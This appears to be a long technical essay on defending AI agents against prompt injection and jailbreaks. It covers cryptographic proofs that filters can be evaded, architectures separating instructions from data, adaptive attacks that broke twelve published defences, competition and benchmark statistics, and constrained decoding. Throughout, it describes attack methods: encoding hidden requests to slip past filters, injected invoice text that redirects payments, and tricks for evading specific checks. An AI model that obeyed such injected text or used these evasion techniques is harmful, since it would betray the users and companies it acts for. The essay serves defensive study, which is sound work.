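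A user can also get around a filter by asking for harmless pieces in separate conversations and combining them. Glukhov and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the model may give only two different answers. The user treats one answer as 0 and the other as 1, and obtains a forbidden text one bit at a time. In practice, the user has to know how the pieces fit together, which may require much of the knowledge that the filter was meant to withhold.

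The argument about codes has little force against a check on payments, because payment software can interpret a request to pay €1,840 to a certain account in only one way. Leaks are different because a hijacked assistant could encode confidential figures in an ordinary-looking email that the attacker would know how to decode. A filter that judges the email's meaning could miss this, whereas FIDES's secrecy rule would not depend on that meaning. Glukhov and colleagues recommend access control for this kind of reason.

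*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that use much less computation than the model they protect. Its proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. The creator multiplies two primes p and q to get n, picks a number r and asks for the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n. Without p and q, the only known way to find it is to start with r and square t times in a row. The creator can take a shortcut by first replacing 2^t with its remainder on division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

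For example, let p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, so that n = 77. Someone who doesn't know the primes has to start with 2 and square it ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time, to get 16. The creator can divide 2^10 = 1,024 by 60, which leaves 4, and calculate 2^4 = 16. With very large primes and a large t, the creator can choose how long the calculation takes everyone else and still do it in a moment.

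In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request using the solution of a puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request look like random digits. Text generators use random digits to choose between possible words, so the attacker feeds these digits to a generator and gets an innocent-looking prompt. The model recovers the digits from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle cannot tell this prompt from a harmless one.

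No ordinary model works this way. Ball and colleagues constructed one that does for their proof, and they acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. They prove that there are models that no weaker filter can protect. The headline of Quanta Magazine's December 2025 article, *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes*, overstates this result. The article also describes a practical counterpart by Jaiden Fairoze and other researchers, who hid requests in a simple letter-substitution code that Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok could decode but the filters in front of them could not.

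This result applies partly to prompt injection. A filter that scans invoices using little compute could miss an instruction that the assistant can decode. But the attack works only if the assistant does decode the text and obey it, and the theorem gives no reason to expect an ordinary assistant to do so.

Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters on output, even ones that run for longer than the model. The result depends on harm being too hard for the filter to recognise. They note that a filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to determine, as when a payment goes to an account not on the company's list.

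### Models built with separate channels

Ball and colleagues conclude that safety has to come from inside the model, and several groups have tried to separate instructions from data there. In their designs, the application labels every token by source, and the author of the text cannot change the label. The designs differ in how the model uses the label.

With segment embeddings, the simplest method, the model learns one vector for each source and adds it to the vectors of all tokens from that source. ASIDE, the design by Zverev and colleagues, instead rotates the vectors of data tokens. It splits each vector into pairs of numbers and turns every pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The word "pay" then has one vector in an instruction and another, at right angles to it, in an invoice supplied as data. The rotation is fixed, so it adds no parameters.

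Zverev and colleagues trained six open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 52,000 ordinary examples, without showing them any attacks. Compared with a standard architecture trained the same way, ASIDE raised the SEP score by 12 to 44 percentage points, while segment embeddings did not consistently raise it. On one set of indirect injections, ASIDE reduced the average attack success rate from 14.7% to 4.9%. On a harder set, the rate fell only from 45% to 36%, and one of the six models did slightly worse with ASIDE than without it.

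Two further experiments help explain the difference. In both designs, a simple classifier can perfectly separate instructions from data using the initial vectors. With segment embeddings, the classifier's accuracy drops in later layers to about the level of a standard model, but with ASIDE it stays higher. When the researchers gave planted probes the unrotated vectors normally used for instructions, the model carried out almost twice as many of them, so the rotation contributes to the resistance.

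ASIDE does not meet the conditions of Pant and colleagues' theorem, although they cite it as the separation the theorem requires. Those conditions require a label that survives every layer in a form that attention cannot modify. ASIDE sets the label once, at the input, and what happens to it afterwards depends on training. An attack success rate of 36% is also hard to reconcile with an enforced boundary.

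ASIDE has also been difficult to transfer to agents. When Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) adapted it to GPT-OSS-20B in *Heads of Security*, the model lost almost all ability to make usable tool calls. It completed about 10% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent work with planted instructions, and almost none in three other benchmarks. Three of the researchers had worked on ASIDE, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the result.

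Other designs use the labels inside attention. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, have four labels: system prompt, the model's own output, user and untrusted data. Besides adding a vector for each label, they change the score that determines how much attention token i pays to token j:

score = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d + B(label of i, label of j).

The first term is the usual one, which depends on content and context. The second is a learned number that starts strongly negative when the model's own tokens or the user's tokens attend to untrusted ones. Zhang and colleagues report attack success rates near zero in tests on Llama-3-8B, compared with 32.5% for the undefended model on their main test. Answers to ordinary requests scored about as well as before when graded by a judging model.

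They describe this as a physical-level separation, but a finite penalty never reduces a weight to zero. With a penalty of 5, each untrusted token keeps e^(−5), or about 0.7%, of its normal weight. If 10 trusted tokens and 1,000 untrusted ones would otherwise have equal scores, the untrusted ones together still receive 40% of the attention, and an attacker can usually increase that share by making the text longer.

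The training data has a more serious weakness. In the examples with attacks, Zhang and colleagues label only the inserted attack as untrusted and the document around it as permitted. Developers of a real application don't know where an attack begins, so they would have to label the whole invoice as untrusted. A model trained to suppress everything with that label might then have trouble reading the amount.

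*Heads of Security* allows for this by adjusting each attention head separately. Each layer has many heads, which run in parallel and tend to specialise. Shilov and colleagues give every head a set of gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply its attention to tokens from each source before the weights are scaled to add up to one. If a head would divide its attention equally between the user's request and a hostile sentence, gates of 1 and 0.1 change the split to 91% and 9%. Another head can keep its gate open so that the model can still use facts from the invoice. In a model with 70 billion parameters, the researchers train only 46,080 numbers and leave everything else unchanged.

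On AgentDojo, the gates reduced the attack success rate of Llama-3.3-70B from 23.1% to 0.9%, and the model completed slightly more of its tasks when nobody attacked it. On another benchmark, AgentDyn, the gates lowered the share of tasks it completed from 34% to 18%. Shilov and colleagues also trained other models to attack GPT-OSS-20B by trial and error. The best of these attackers succeeded 97% of the time against the undefended model, 85% against one with SecAlign's training and 10% against one with gates. The 10% may understate what a better attacker could do, because the attacker that practised on the gated model rarely succeeded during training and so had little to learn from. An attack with full access to the parameters still succeeded half the time, though it needed about three times the usual computation.

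Shilov and colleagues repeated the role probes on the gated model. It recognised tool results as tool results much more accurately, and planted orders looked less like user text. This supports the explanation in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* more strongly than success rates alone could, because the researchers changed how the model handles sources and its resistance to injection also improved. However, the gates made the model report fewer injections. When asked to summarise emails and report any injections, it reported 3% of them, compared with 11% without gates, presumably because most heads now attended to them less.

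Both attention designs treat the model's own output as more trustworthy than outside text, so if the model copies a hostile sentence into its reasoning, the copy loses the untrusted label. FIDES avoids this by combining labels.

Pant and colleagues name two stricter designs but build neither. A hard attention mask sets the penalty to minus infinity, which makes the attention weight exactly zero. Models already use such a mask to prevent a token from attending to later ones. Disjoint encoders process trusted and untrusted text in separate networks, which exchange information only through a restricted interface.

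| Design | What limits the influence of untrusted text on a control decision | Does it escape the theorem? |
|---|---|---|
| Segment embeddings | Training, helped by a label at the input | No |
| ASIDE | Training, helped by a stronger label at the input | No, although Pant and colleagues count it as an escape |
| Learned attention penalty | A penalty that leaves every token some weight | No |
| Attention gates | Gates that never close completely | No |
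| Hard attention mask | Zero weight on every forbidden path | Yes, if the mask also covers indirect paths |
| Disjoint encoders | The interface between the two networks | Yes |

The first four make separation easier to learn and can make attacks much rarer, but they do not enforce it. The theorem does not apply to the last two, or to external policy engines, because a fixed structure enforces the separation. Indirect paths make a mask hard to design. If the deciding token cannot attend to the invoice but can attend to a token that has, the invoice's content reaches the decision one layer later. Blocking every path would also prevent the assistant from learning the amount. Some information therefore has to get through, which makes the design similar to Willison's Dual LLM and raises the same question of what the quarantined side may pass on.

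Even perfect separation of instructions from data would not protect the invoice assistant completely. An attacker can state that the printing firm has changed banks and give a new account number, instead of ordering the assistant to pay a different account. The statement contains no instruction, so a model that separates the two perfectly would treat it as data, extract the new account number correctly and pay the attacker.

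## Do trained defences and filters hold against an attacker who adapts?

Training and filters can't guarantee that they will stop the next hostile text, so their value depends on how often they fail against someone who studies them and keeps trying. The measured failure rate can depend heavily on which attacks are tested. Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected tasks, let through 2% of the standard attacks in AgentDojo's simulated office work. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) searched for new attacks against it in the same setting and got 96% through.

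### Why a fixed list of attacks overstates security

The 2% came from a fixed list of texts that had fooled some earlier model. Such a list is easy to run and lets researchers compare results. But developers often design or train a defence against those same attacks, so a good score may only mean that it handles attacks they already knew. Although doing well on familiar cases is still useful in most of machine learning, an attacker will choose unfamiliar ones.

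Nasr and colleagues borrow their standard from cryptography. They assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power. If a cluster of ordinary processors can break a defence in 24 hours, they don't count it as secure. They recall that variants of simple, known attacks kept breaking newly published defences in image recognition. They consider the testing of language-model defences in 2025 worse than the testing there a decade earlier, because most papers reused old attacks or ran a generic attack program without adjusting it to the defence.

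Several of these researchers work for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the criticism comes partly from inside the companies that rely most on training and filters.

### Twelve published defences

The team chose the attack method that looked most promising against each of twelve defences. For most of these defences, the originally reported success rates for attackers were near zero. In every method, the attacker repeatedly tries some texts, scores how close each came to the goal, keeps the best and derives new ones from them.

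The methods differ in how they produce new texts. One uses the model's parameters to calculate which token changes would help, though this was still unreliable. Another uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to propose texts that score well. A third, the search attack, has a language model rewrite the most successful texts over many generations. The team also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

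| Kind of defence | Defence | Result of the automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training | StruQ | Succeeded in every case tested |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 96% |
| | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Filter | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden test | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |
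| | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

RPO and Circuit Breakers are meant to stop jailbreaks, and the other ten defences mainly concern prompt injection. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model working on it. One attack that beat it presented the attacker's instruction as a step the agent had to complete before it could do the user's task. Repeating the request does little against this attack, because the model treats the attacker's instruction as part of carrying out the request.

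MELON, a defence against prompt injection, runs the agent a second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls again. An attacker who knows this can evade the check by writing an injected instruction that applies only in the first run.

On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time, meaning that at least one person in a large group found a way in. Most individuals may have failed, but a company that puts an assistant on the internet also faces a large group.

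The percentages in the table can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues tested each one largely on the benchmark its designers had used. The percentages also measure what an attacker achieves after a long search with feedback, so they don't show how often a single hostile email would work. The team asked whether each defence could be broken and deliberately ignored the cost of doing so. Their results are compatible with Google's more modest aim for Gemini, to make attacks harder and more expensive, but not with a claim that any of the twelve defences stops a determined attacker.

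### Filters used as guards

Of the defences in the study, the four filters are the closest to a reference monitor. Three are small language models trained on examples of harmless prompts and known attacks. The fourth, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary.

The search attack used each filter's verdict and confidence score to measure whether a rewording was closer to passing. A commercial service can withhold the score, which would slow this kind of search. It would not stop human attackers, since the human participants had limited feedback and still produced 123 successful injections against the filters under the strictest setting.

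Many of the texts that got through were not obviously hostile. One resembled an office memo about which file to delete after rescheduling a meeting. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a filter could not flag such texts without blocking many more legitimate ones, since nothing in the wording distinguishes them.

The attacks also got past the agent and every filter tested when several filters were combined. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one part of a defence because filters are easy to install and block unsophisticated attacks. But a check whose verdict an attacker can change in at least 71% of cases is not tamper-proof by Anderson's standard. The study did not test a check like Anthropic's outgoing classifier, which judges the agent's action without reading the untrusted text.

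Researchers often use a model to judge whether an attack has succeeded. An attack optimised against this judge may fool it instead of the agent, which would distort the results. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

### A public competition and its benchmark

The models of 2026 are much harder to hijack than most of those behind the twelve defences. The largest public source of evidence is a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI developers and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios.

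In each scenario, the attacker controlled one passage of an email, file or web page. The attacker had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and, in most scenarios, leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. In one scenario, the attacker had to make the agent mark an email about an urgent contract deadline as read and omit it from its inbox summary.

Participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648, or 3.2%, succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. Counting only the 67,634 submissions, the overall success rate was 12.8%. For every model, successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts until the end, so there was no sign that participants were running out of attacks.

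Gray Swan later built a benchmark from attacks submitted to its competitions. The version in Anthropic's July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5 has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they had worked against several models. Schneier's figures for Opus 5, 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% for fifteen, come from this version. After fifteen attempts, the figure was 5.5% for Opus 5's predecessor, Opus 4.8, and 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best model from another company. The comparison probably doesn't favour Claude, because Gray Swan tested Claude models without additional safeguards, while the other companies' public services may have had some.

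By the standard of Nasr and colleagues, though, this benchmark is a fixed list. Skilled people wrote the attacks, but they were not targeting Opus 5. Anthropic's September 2026 report on Claude Fable 5.1 says that models used in the competitions usually do worse on the benchmark because participants tailored attacks to them, so it leaves those models out of the comparison.

The list also goes out of date. By September, Anthropic was reporting on 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and the figure for Opus 5 after fifteen attempts had risen from 2.0% to 4.8%. Part of that rise may come from a change in procedure, because some requests that looked related to hacking went to the older Opus 4.8 in the September tests. Fable 5.1 scored 1.0%, and the best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 9.2%.

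### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Anthropic also tests its models against attackers who learn. For coding and computer use it employs Shade, a Gray Swan tool that improves its attacks through search, reinforcement learning and human advice. For browsing it uses attacks by professional testers. These are the July results for Opus 5 with extended reasoning:

| Task | Scenarios × attempts | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | With safeguards |
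|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 × 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18%, 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 14 × 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25%, 1 of 14 |
| Browsing | 129 × 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |

The safeguards were the probes alone for coding and computer use, and both of Anthropic's checks for browsing.

In coding, 0.56% sounds like a very low rate, yet the attacker broke almost a third of the scenarios. Suppose that every attempt in every scenario had the same independent chance of success, p = 0.0056. The probability of at least one success in 200 attempts would then be

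1 − (1 − p)^200 = 1 − 0.9944^200 ≈ 0.67.

The attacker should have broken about 27 of the 40 scenarios, or 67%. The actual figure was 13, or 32.5%.

The gap arises because all the successes, about 45 in 8,000 attempts (0.56%), fell within 13 of the 40 scenarios. The success rate in those 13 was about 1.7%. If each attempt on them has that chance of succeeding, the expected number broken after 200 attempts per scenario is between 12 and 13, close to the 13 observed.

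For any given average success rate, the expected number of broken scenarios is highest when all scenarios are equally weak, and any spread between weak and strong ones lowers it. Similar attempts also lower it, because if one fails, the next is likely to fail too. The shortfall from 67% is therefore evidence that the 27 scenarios that held are harder to break than average and that the 13 that didn't are easier.

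Computer use is the extreme case, because all of the roughly 15 successes occurred in one of the 14 scenarios, where the attacker succeeded on about 7.5% of attempts. The average success rate was 0.54%, and if that rate applied to every scenario, nine or ten of them would be expected to break. The average also implies that an attacker would need about 185 attempts to succeed, but one who knew the weak scenario would need about 13. The probes roughly halved the number of successes but did not eliminate the vulnerability.

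An average weights every scenario equally, but an attacker can concentrate on the weakest one. The average also depends on which scenarios the testers include. If Gray Swan added 40 coding scenarios in which no attack works, the rate for Opus 5 would fall from 0.56% to 0.28% and the share of scenarios broken would also halve, but the 13 weak scenarios would be just as weak. A company would learn more from the rate in the worst scenario that resembles its own use, and from the number of attempts an attacker can make before somebody notices.

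Even the 27 scenarios that held may not be immune. After 200 failed attacks in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence.

An older model shows the same pattern over more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark with especially strong attacks. Attacks succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. That estimate is close for ten attempts, but after a hundred the model still resisted in more than a third of cases. The same model had the lowest rate in the public competition, 0.5%, so a vendor could correctly quote any of four success rates for it, from 0.5% to 63%.

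Few companies publish enough for such calculations. In a June 2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported how attack success rises with repeated attempts, OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks, and Google gave no injection figures for its Gemini 3 models. Most of the detailed evidence about current models therefore comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the results.

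### How far the tests resemble a real attacker

Anthropic says its tests deliberately favour the attacker, who practises on the same scenarios used in the test and gets many attempts at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know how a company has set up its agent, and risks being caught with each failed attempt.

In another respect, the coding test may be easier for the model to withstand than a real attack. Gray Swan trains Shade on the scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it against the newest one without further training, whereas a criminal could practise on the newest model directly.

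Such figures are unstable. When Anthropic repeated the coding test in September, Opus 5 failed on 2.68% of attempts, up from 0.56%, and in 27 of 40 scenarios, up from 13. The most likely cause is the change in procedure that also affected the benchmark, which passed some requests to the older Opus 4.8. That model had failed on about 7% of attempts in July, so if it received a third of the requests, its failures would account for the whole increase. A stronger attacker is a less likely explanation, because Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic does not list among the models tested with this fallback, scored almost the same as before. If this is right, a safeguard meant to stop the model from helping hackers made the system easier to hijack, because it passed work to a weaker model.

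Fable 5.1 did even worse in this test, with 9.26% of attempts successful and 31 of 40 scenarios broken. Probes reduced these figures to 2.05% and 18 scenarios. Yet it was the most resistant model on the Gray Swan benchmark, where attackers given fifteen attempts at a coding scenario succeeded only 0.3% of the time. The two tests use different scenarios, so the results don't contradict each other, but a buyer who had seen only the benchmark would have had no warning of the 9.26% success rate.

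Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test. It also warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 in November.

The most impressive result for layered defences is that no browser attack succeeded once both checks were on. Zero broken scenarios out of 129 is statistically compatible with up to 2.3% of similar scenarios being breakable. That figure rests on a large assumption, that the attackers as well as the tasks would be similar. The browser attacks in the September report came from tests on the older Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reused them on later models, so nobody in that test was learning how to get past the two checks.

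Anthropic had hired a company called Trajectory Labs to test Opus 5 with both checks in its coding agent, and no attack succeeded in 72 scenarios with ten attempts each. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) describes an attack that a security researcher using that name built for this particular system. When a user simply asked the agent to summarise a website, the attacker's code ended up running on the user's computer in 60% to 80% of attempts. The sample was small, and one case chosen by the researcher gives no estimate of how common such weaknesses are, but it does show that 0% on 72 scenarios didn't mean the system was secure. wunderwuzzi advises continuing to run the agent in an isolated environment and monitoring it.

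### Whether training on more attacks helps

If attackers can always find a new attack, developers can add it to the training data and retrain the model, but how much this helps depends on which attacks they collect. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282.

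The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three kinds of attack that neither had been trained on. The most successful kind worked against the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks (47.5%), and against the copy trained on the smaller one in 11 (27.5%).

They suspect that once either tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it tends to use that trick everywhere. Both tools have checks meant to force variety, but the checks compare wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of versions of a few tricks may learn to resist little besides those tricks.

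The evidence for the surprising result, that training on the larger collection of attacks worked less well, is thin. A difference of eight tasks out of 40 could be chance. The larger collection did worse in three of four comparisons, but a fair coin would give three or more heads out of four almost a third of the time. The researchers had also picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks worked on them before training. Both copies of the model were trained, so the comparison doesn't imply that training made the model weaker than no training. The more cautious conclusion, that the number of attacks in a training set is a poor measure of its value, needs much less evidence.

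It also agrees with what Nasr and colleagues found for StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, which were trained on attacks prepared in advance. They point out that in image recognition, training gave real resistance only when developers searched for new attacks against the model during training, and then only to the kinds of attack they searched for. OpenAI's repeated retraining of its browser agent is closer to that approach.

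Developers of attack tools have started to reward varied techniques. The Waterloo group's own system, PIPETTE, gives its attacker extra credit for a working attack that uses a new technique, and trains the agent to check, before each action, whether that action serves the user's request. After this training, standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, and Qwen3-4B completed slightly more ordinary tasks than it had before. Attackers who rewrote their texts about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 weak tasks. *AutoPI* (2026) notes that Google's process for testing Gemini 4 also rewards new manipulation techniques, but that Google has not published how many kinds of technique the process covers.

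### Why there are so few known incidents

Researchers have demonstrated prompt injection against many commercial products, but OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, observed in August 2026 that real incidents remained few.

Better defences can explain only part of why incidents are rare. In late 2025, adaptive attacks beat nearly every published defence, and attackers could hijack all 13 models in the public competition. If incidents were already rare then, something other than the defences was keeping them rare.

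Real attacks are harder than those in the competition, because participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for single-step attacks of this kind, not an estimate of what happens in practice. The added difficulty protects a company with an unusual, private set-up more than one that uses a popular product in the ordinary way, because an attacker can buy the popular product and practise on it.

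Attackers may also have had little to gain. Many companies are still only trying agents out, and a thief would gain less from an agent that drafts replies for a person to send than from an ordinary fraudulent email to the accounts department. If so, incidents will increase as agents gain the power to make payments, much as they did with SQL injection.

Some incidents probably go unnoticed. Users tend to read only an agent's final answer, and thousands of the winning attacks in the competition left no trace in it. The records of tool calls would show the harmful action, but Dziemian and colleagues consider them too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. If the invoice assistant paid €1,840 to the wrong account, the company might find out only when the printing firm complained, and it could easily record the loss as ordinary invoice fraud. Nobody knows how many incidents go unnoticed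 this way, but many large losses would be hard to overlook.

Low rewards and the difficulty of attacking an unfamiliar system seem to best explain most of the shortfall. Neither should give much comfort to a company that is about to let an assistant make payments, because that ability raises the reward for attacking it.

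## What does a constraint on the model's output guarantee?

Besides trying to make the model harder to fool, a company that wants its assistant to make payments can decide in advance which outputs the rest of the system will accept, and make all others impossible, whatever an attacker writes in an invoice. No attack success rate can provide this guarantee. The guarantee's value depends on which outputs the company permits.

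### Constrained decoding, one token at a time

The usual method is constrained decoding. The developer describes the permitted outputs with a grammar, which is a set of rules for building valid texts out of symbols, or with a schema, which lists the fields of a record and the type of each. Most schemas describe records in JSON, a standard text format for data, and software turns the schema into a grammar before the model starts writing. The following steps then repeat for every token:

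1. The model calculates a score for each token in its vocabulary, as it always does.
2. A parser, which is a program that follows the grammar, supplies the current position in the output, such as "inside the decision field, after the opening quotation mark".
3. From this parser state, the engine works out which tokens could still lead to a valid text.
4. The engine sets the score of every other token to minus infinity, so softmax gives those tokens a probability of exactly zero.
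5. The decoder picks one of the remaining tokens, and the parser moves forward.

Softmax also rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. If p(t) is the probability of a token before blocking and V is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability is

q(t) = p(t) / Σ p(v), summed over every v in V.

Suppose the invoice assistant may answer only "pay" or "hold", and each word is a single token. The model gives "pay" a probability of 0.10, "hold" 0.05 and everything else 0.85. Blocking everything else raises "pay" to 0.10 / 0.15 = 0.67 and "hold" to 0.05 / 0.15 = 0.33. No text in the invoice can produce a third answer. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves the general rule that, after each token chosen this way, the output so far is the start of some valid text.

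Tokens rarely match a grammar's symbols this neatly. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small formal language whose operators include `bvand`, `bvor` and `bvlshr`. A model may write `bvand` as `b`, then `v`, then the rest. The parser advances only when it has a complete symbol, so its state after "bv" is the same as before the "b". A second program, the lexer, groups characters into symbols and tracks which ones "bv" could still become. The engine can then allow a token that starts with "a", "l" or "o" and block one that starts with "x". A token can also end one symbol and begin another, as when one token contains both a closing quotation mark and the comma after it. The engine has to check both parts, or an invalid character could get through.

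Checking the whole vocabulary at every step would be slow. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) builds on the observation that most tokens are valid or invalid at a given point in the grammar regardless of what came before. Its engine stores those results and checks only the remaining tokens while the model runs. It also switches grammars when the model outputs a tool's name, since each tool takes different arguments. In tests on tool calls, it prepared a grammar in about 10 milliseconds, compared with more than 1,000 for its predecessor, XGrammar. With models of up to eight billion parameters, total response time stayed within 6% of unconstrained generation, so speed is no longer much of a reason to leave output unconstrained.

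### Unfinished and invalid outputs

An output that is valid so far may never be finished. Developers limit how many tokens a model can produce, and an ordinary engine stops at the limit, even in the middle of a record. *TruncProof* (Kato and Tarashima, 2026) tested this with 100 tasks in which a small model had to turn a description into JSON, using at most 1.1 times as many tokens as the correct answer. Three existing engines produced complete, valid JSON in only 1% to 36% of cases, depending on the model and settings, mainly because the models used up tokens on spaces and line breaks. The paper's method calculates at each step how many tokens are needed to finish the text and blocks any token that would leave too few. All its outputs were valid JSON.

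The same experiment shows that output can be valid JSON without fitting the requested schema or giving the correct answer. With ordinary decoding, only 62% of TruncProof's outputs on one model and 51% on the other fitted the schema in the prompt, because the grammar described JSON in general. Only 21% and 2% matched the correct answer. A slower search through alternative outputs raised the share of correct answers to 58% and 41%.

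A high token limit does not always help either. In *Stay Within Your Bounds* (2026), raising the limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens barely changed the share of outputs that satisfied their schema. A model can keep opening lists inside other lists, each valid at that point, and never close them.

Commercial services have further exceptions. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the developer guide to this feature of Claude, lists several:

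- If Claude refuses a request for safety reasons, the refusal overrides the schema, but the service still returns the status code for success.
- A response that reaches the token limit may be incomplete.
- An item from a fixed list may come back with different capital letters.
- A schema cannot set a minimum or maximum for a number, or a maximum length for a text.
- The grammar for a JSON answer does not cover the model's reasoning or its tool calls. Developers have to turn on a separate strict mode for each tool.

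A company with a €5,000 payment limit therefore can't put that limit in the schema and has to check it in its own code.

### How blocking tokens changes the answer

In the example above, 85% of the probability belonged to outputs that the grammar doesn't permit. If most of that was for "ask a person", the constraint has turned an assistant that usually asks for help into one that pays two times out of three. The final output doesn't show this change. Including "ask" among the permitted answers fixes the problem.

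Blocking can also change the relative probabilities of valid texts. In an example that Özgü and colleagues adapt from earlier work, a grammar permits 17 five-digit strings: 00000 and the 16 strings of zeros and ones that begin with 1. The model chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability at each step, so every string is equally likely before blocking, and each valid string should have a probability of 1/17 afterwards. Constrained decoding instead gives 00000 a probability of 1/2, because the grammar allows either digit first but only zeros after an initial 0.

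The correct weight for a token is its probability multiplied by the chance that the unconstrained model would then complete a valid text. For 0 this is 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32, and for 1 it is 1/2 × 1 = 1/2. Scaled to add up to one, the weights become 1/17 and 16/17.

Nobody can calculate that chance exactly for a real model, so Özgü and colleagues train a small program to estimate it from the parser state, the lexer state and the candidate token. By a standard measure, this brought the output four to five times closer to the correct distribution on average, and it took at most 1.25 times as long as plain blocking.

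Every output is still valid despite the distortion, so the guarantee holds, but the answer is less trustworthy as a judgement. Suppose an unconstrained model would have started its answer with "pay attention, this looks like a duplicate". The grammar allows the first token, "pay", and then ends the answer there.

### Why an attacker can still change the decision

Even with a perfect engine, a constraint would determine only the form of the output. The text of the invoice would still influence which permitted output the model produces. This is a much larger limitation than flaws in the engine.

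Suppose an invoice is a duplicate, and the model gives "pay" a probability of 0.02 and "hold" 0.60. After the engine blocks every other answer, the model outputs "pay" about 3% of the time. The attacker then adds a sentence that raises "pay" to 0.45 and lowers "hold" to 0.05, and the model outputs "pay" 90% of the time. Both answers fit the grammar, so the engine blocks neither and the parser reports no error. The constraint doesn't hinder this attack because the attacker wants one of the permitted outputs.

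Some rules also can't be enforced one token at a time. Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, argues for hard constraints on AI-written code, but points out that a half-written program that hasn't cleaned its user's input may still do so later, so the rule can't be enforced by blocking a particular token. He therefore favours models that generate the whole program at once. Generating the whole output at once still wouldn't help the invoice assistant, because whether the company owes €1,840 depends on what it ordered, and a grammar for the assistant's output doesn't contain that information.

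### How much an attacker can send through each type

A constraint on the model's output limits how much information an attacker can send to the rest of the system. Even if the attacker has taken over the quarantined model, which reads untrusted text, and chooses its output, an output with N possible values can carry at most log₂ N bits.

| Permitted output | Possible values | Most an attacker can send |
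|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| Pay, hold or ask | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| One of 40 approved suppliers | 40 | 5.3 bits |
| A whole number from 1 to 10,000 | 10,000 | 13.3 bits |
| An 18-digit account number | 10¹⁸ | 60 bits |
| 200 characters of free text | 95²⁰⁰ | 1,314 bits |

The last row allows the 95 printable ASCII characters. Two hundred characters are enough for two or three sentences of instructions. With 1.6 bits, the attacker can only choose among three answers that the developer has already planned for.

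A single free-text field removes this advantage. Suppose a developer adds a note of up to 200 characters to a record that contains a decision and an amount of up to €10,000. The record can now carry about 1,329 bits, 99% of them in the note. The grammar requires quotation marks around the note but accepts any sentence inside them, including one from an attacker. If the privileged model then reads the record, it reads the attacker's text.

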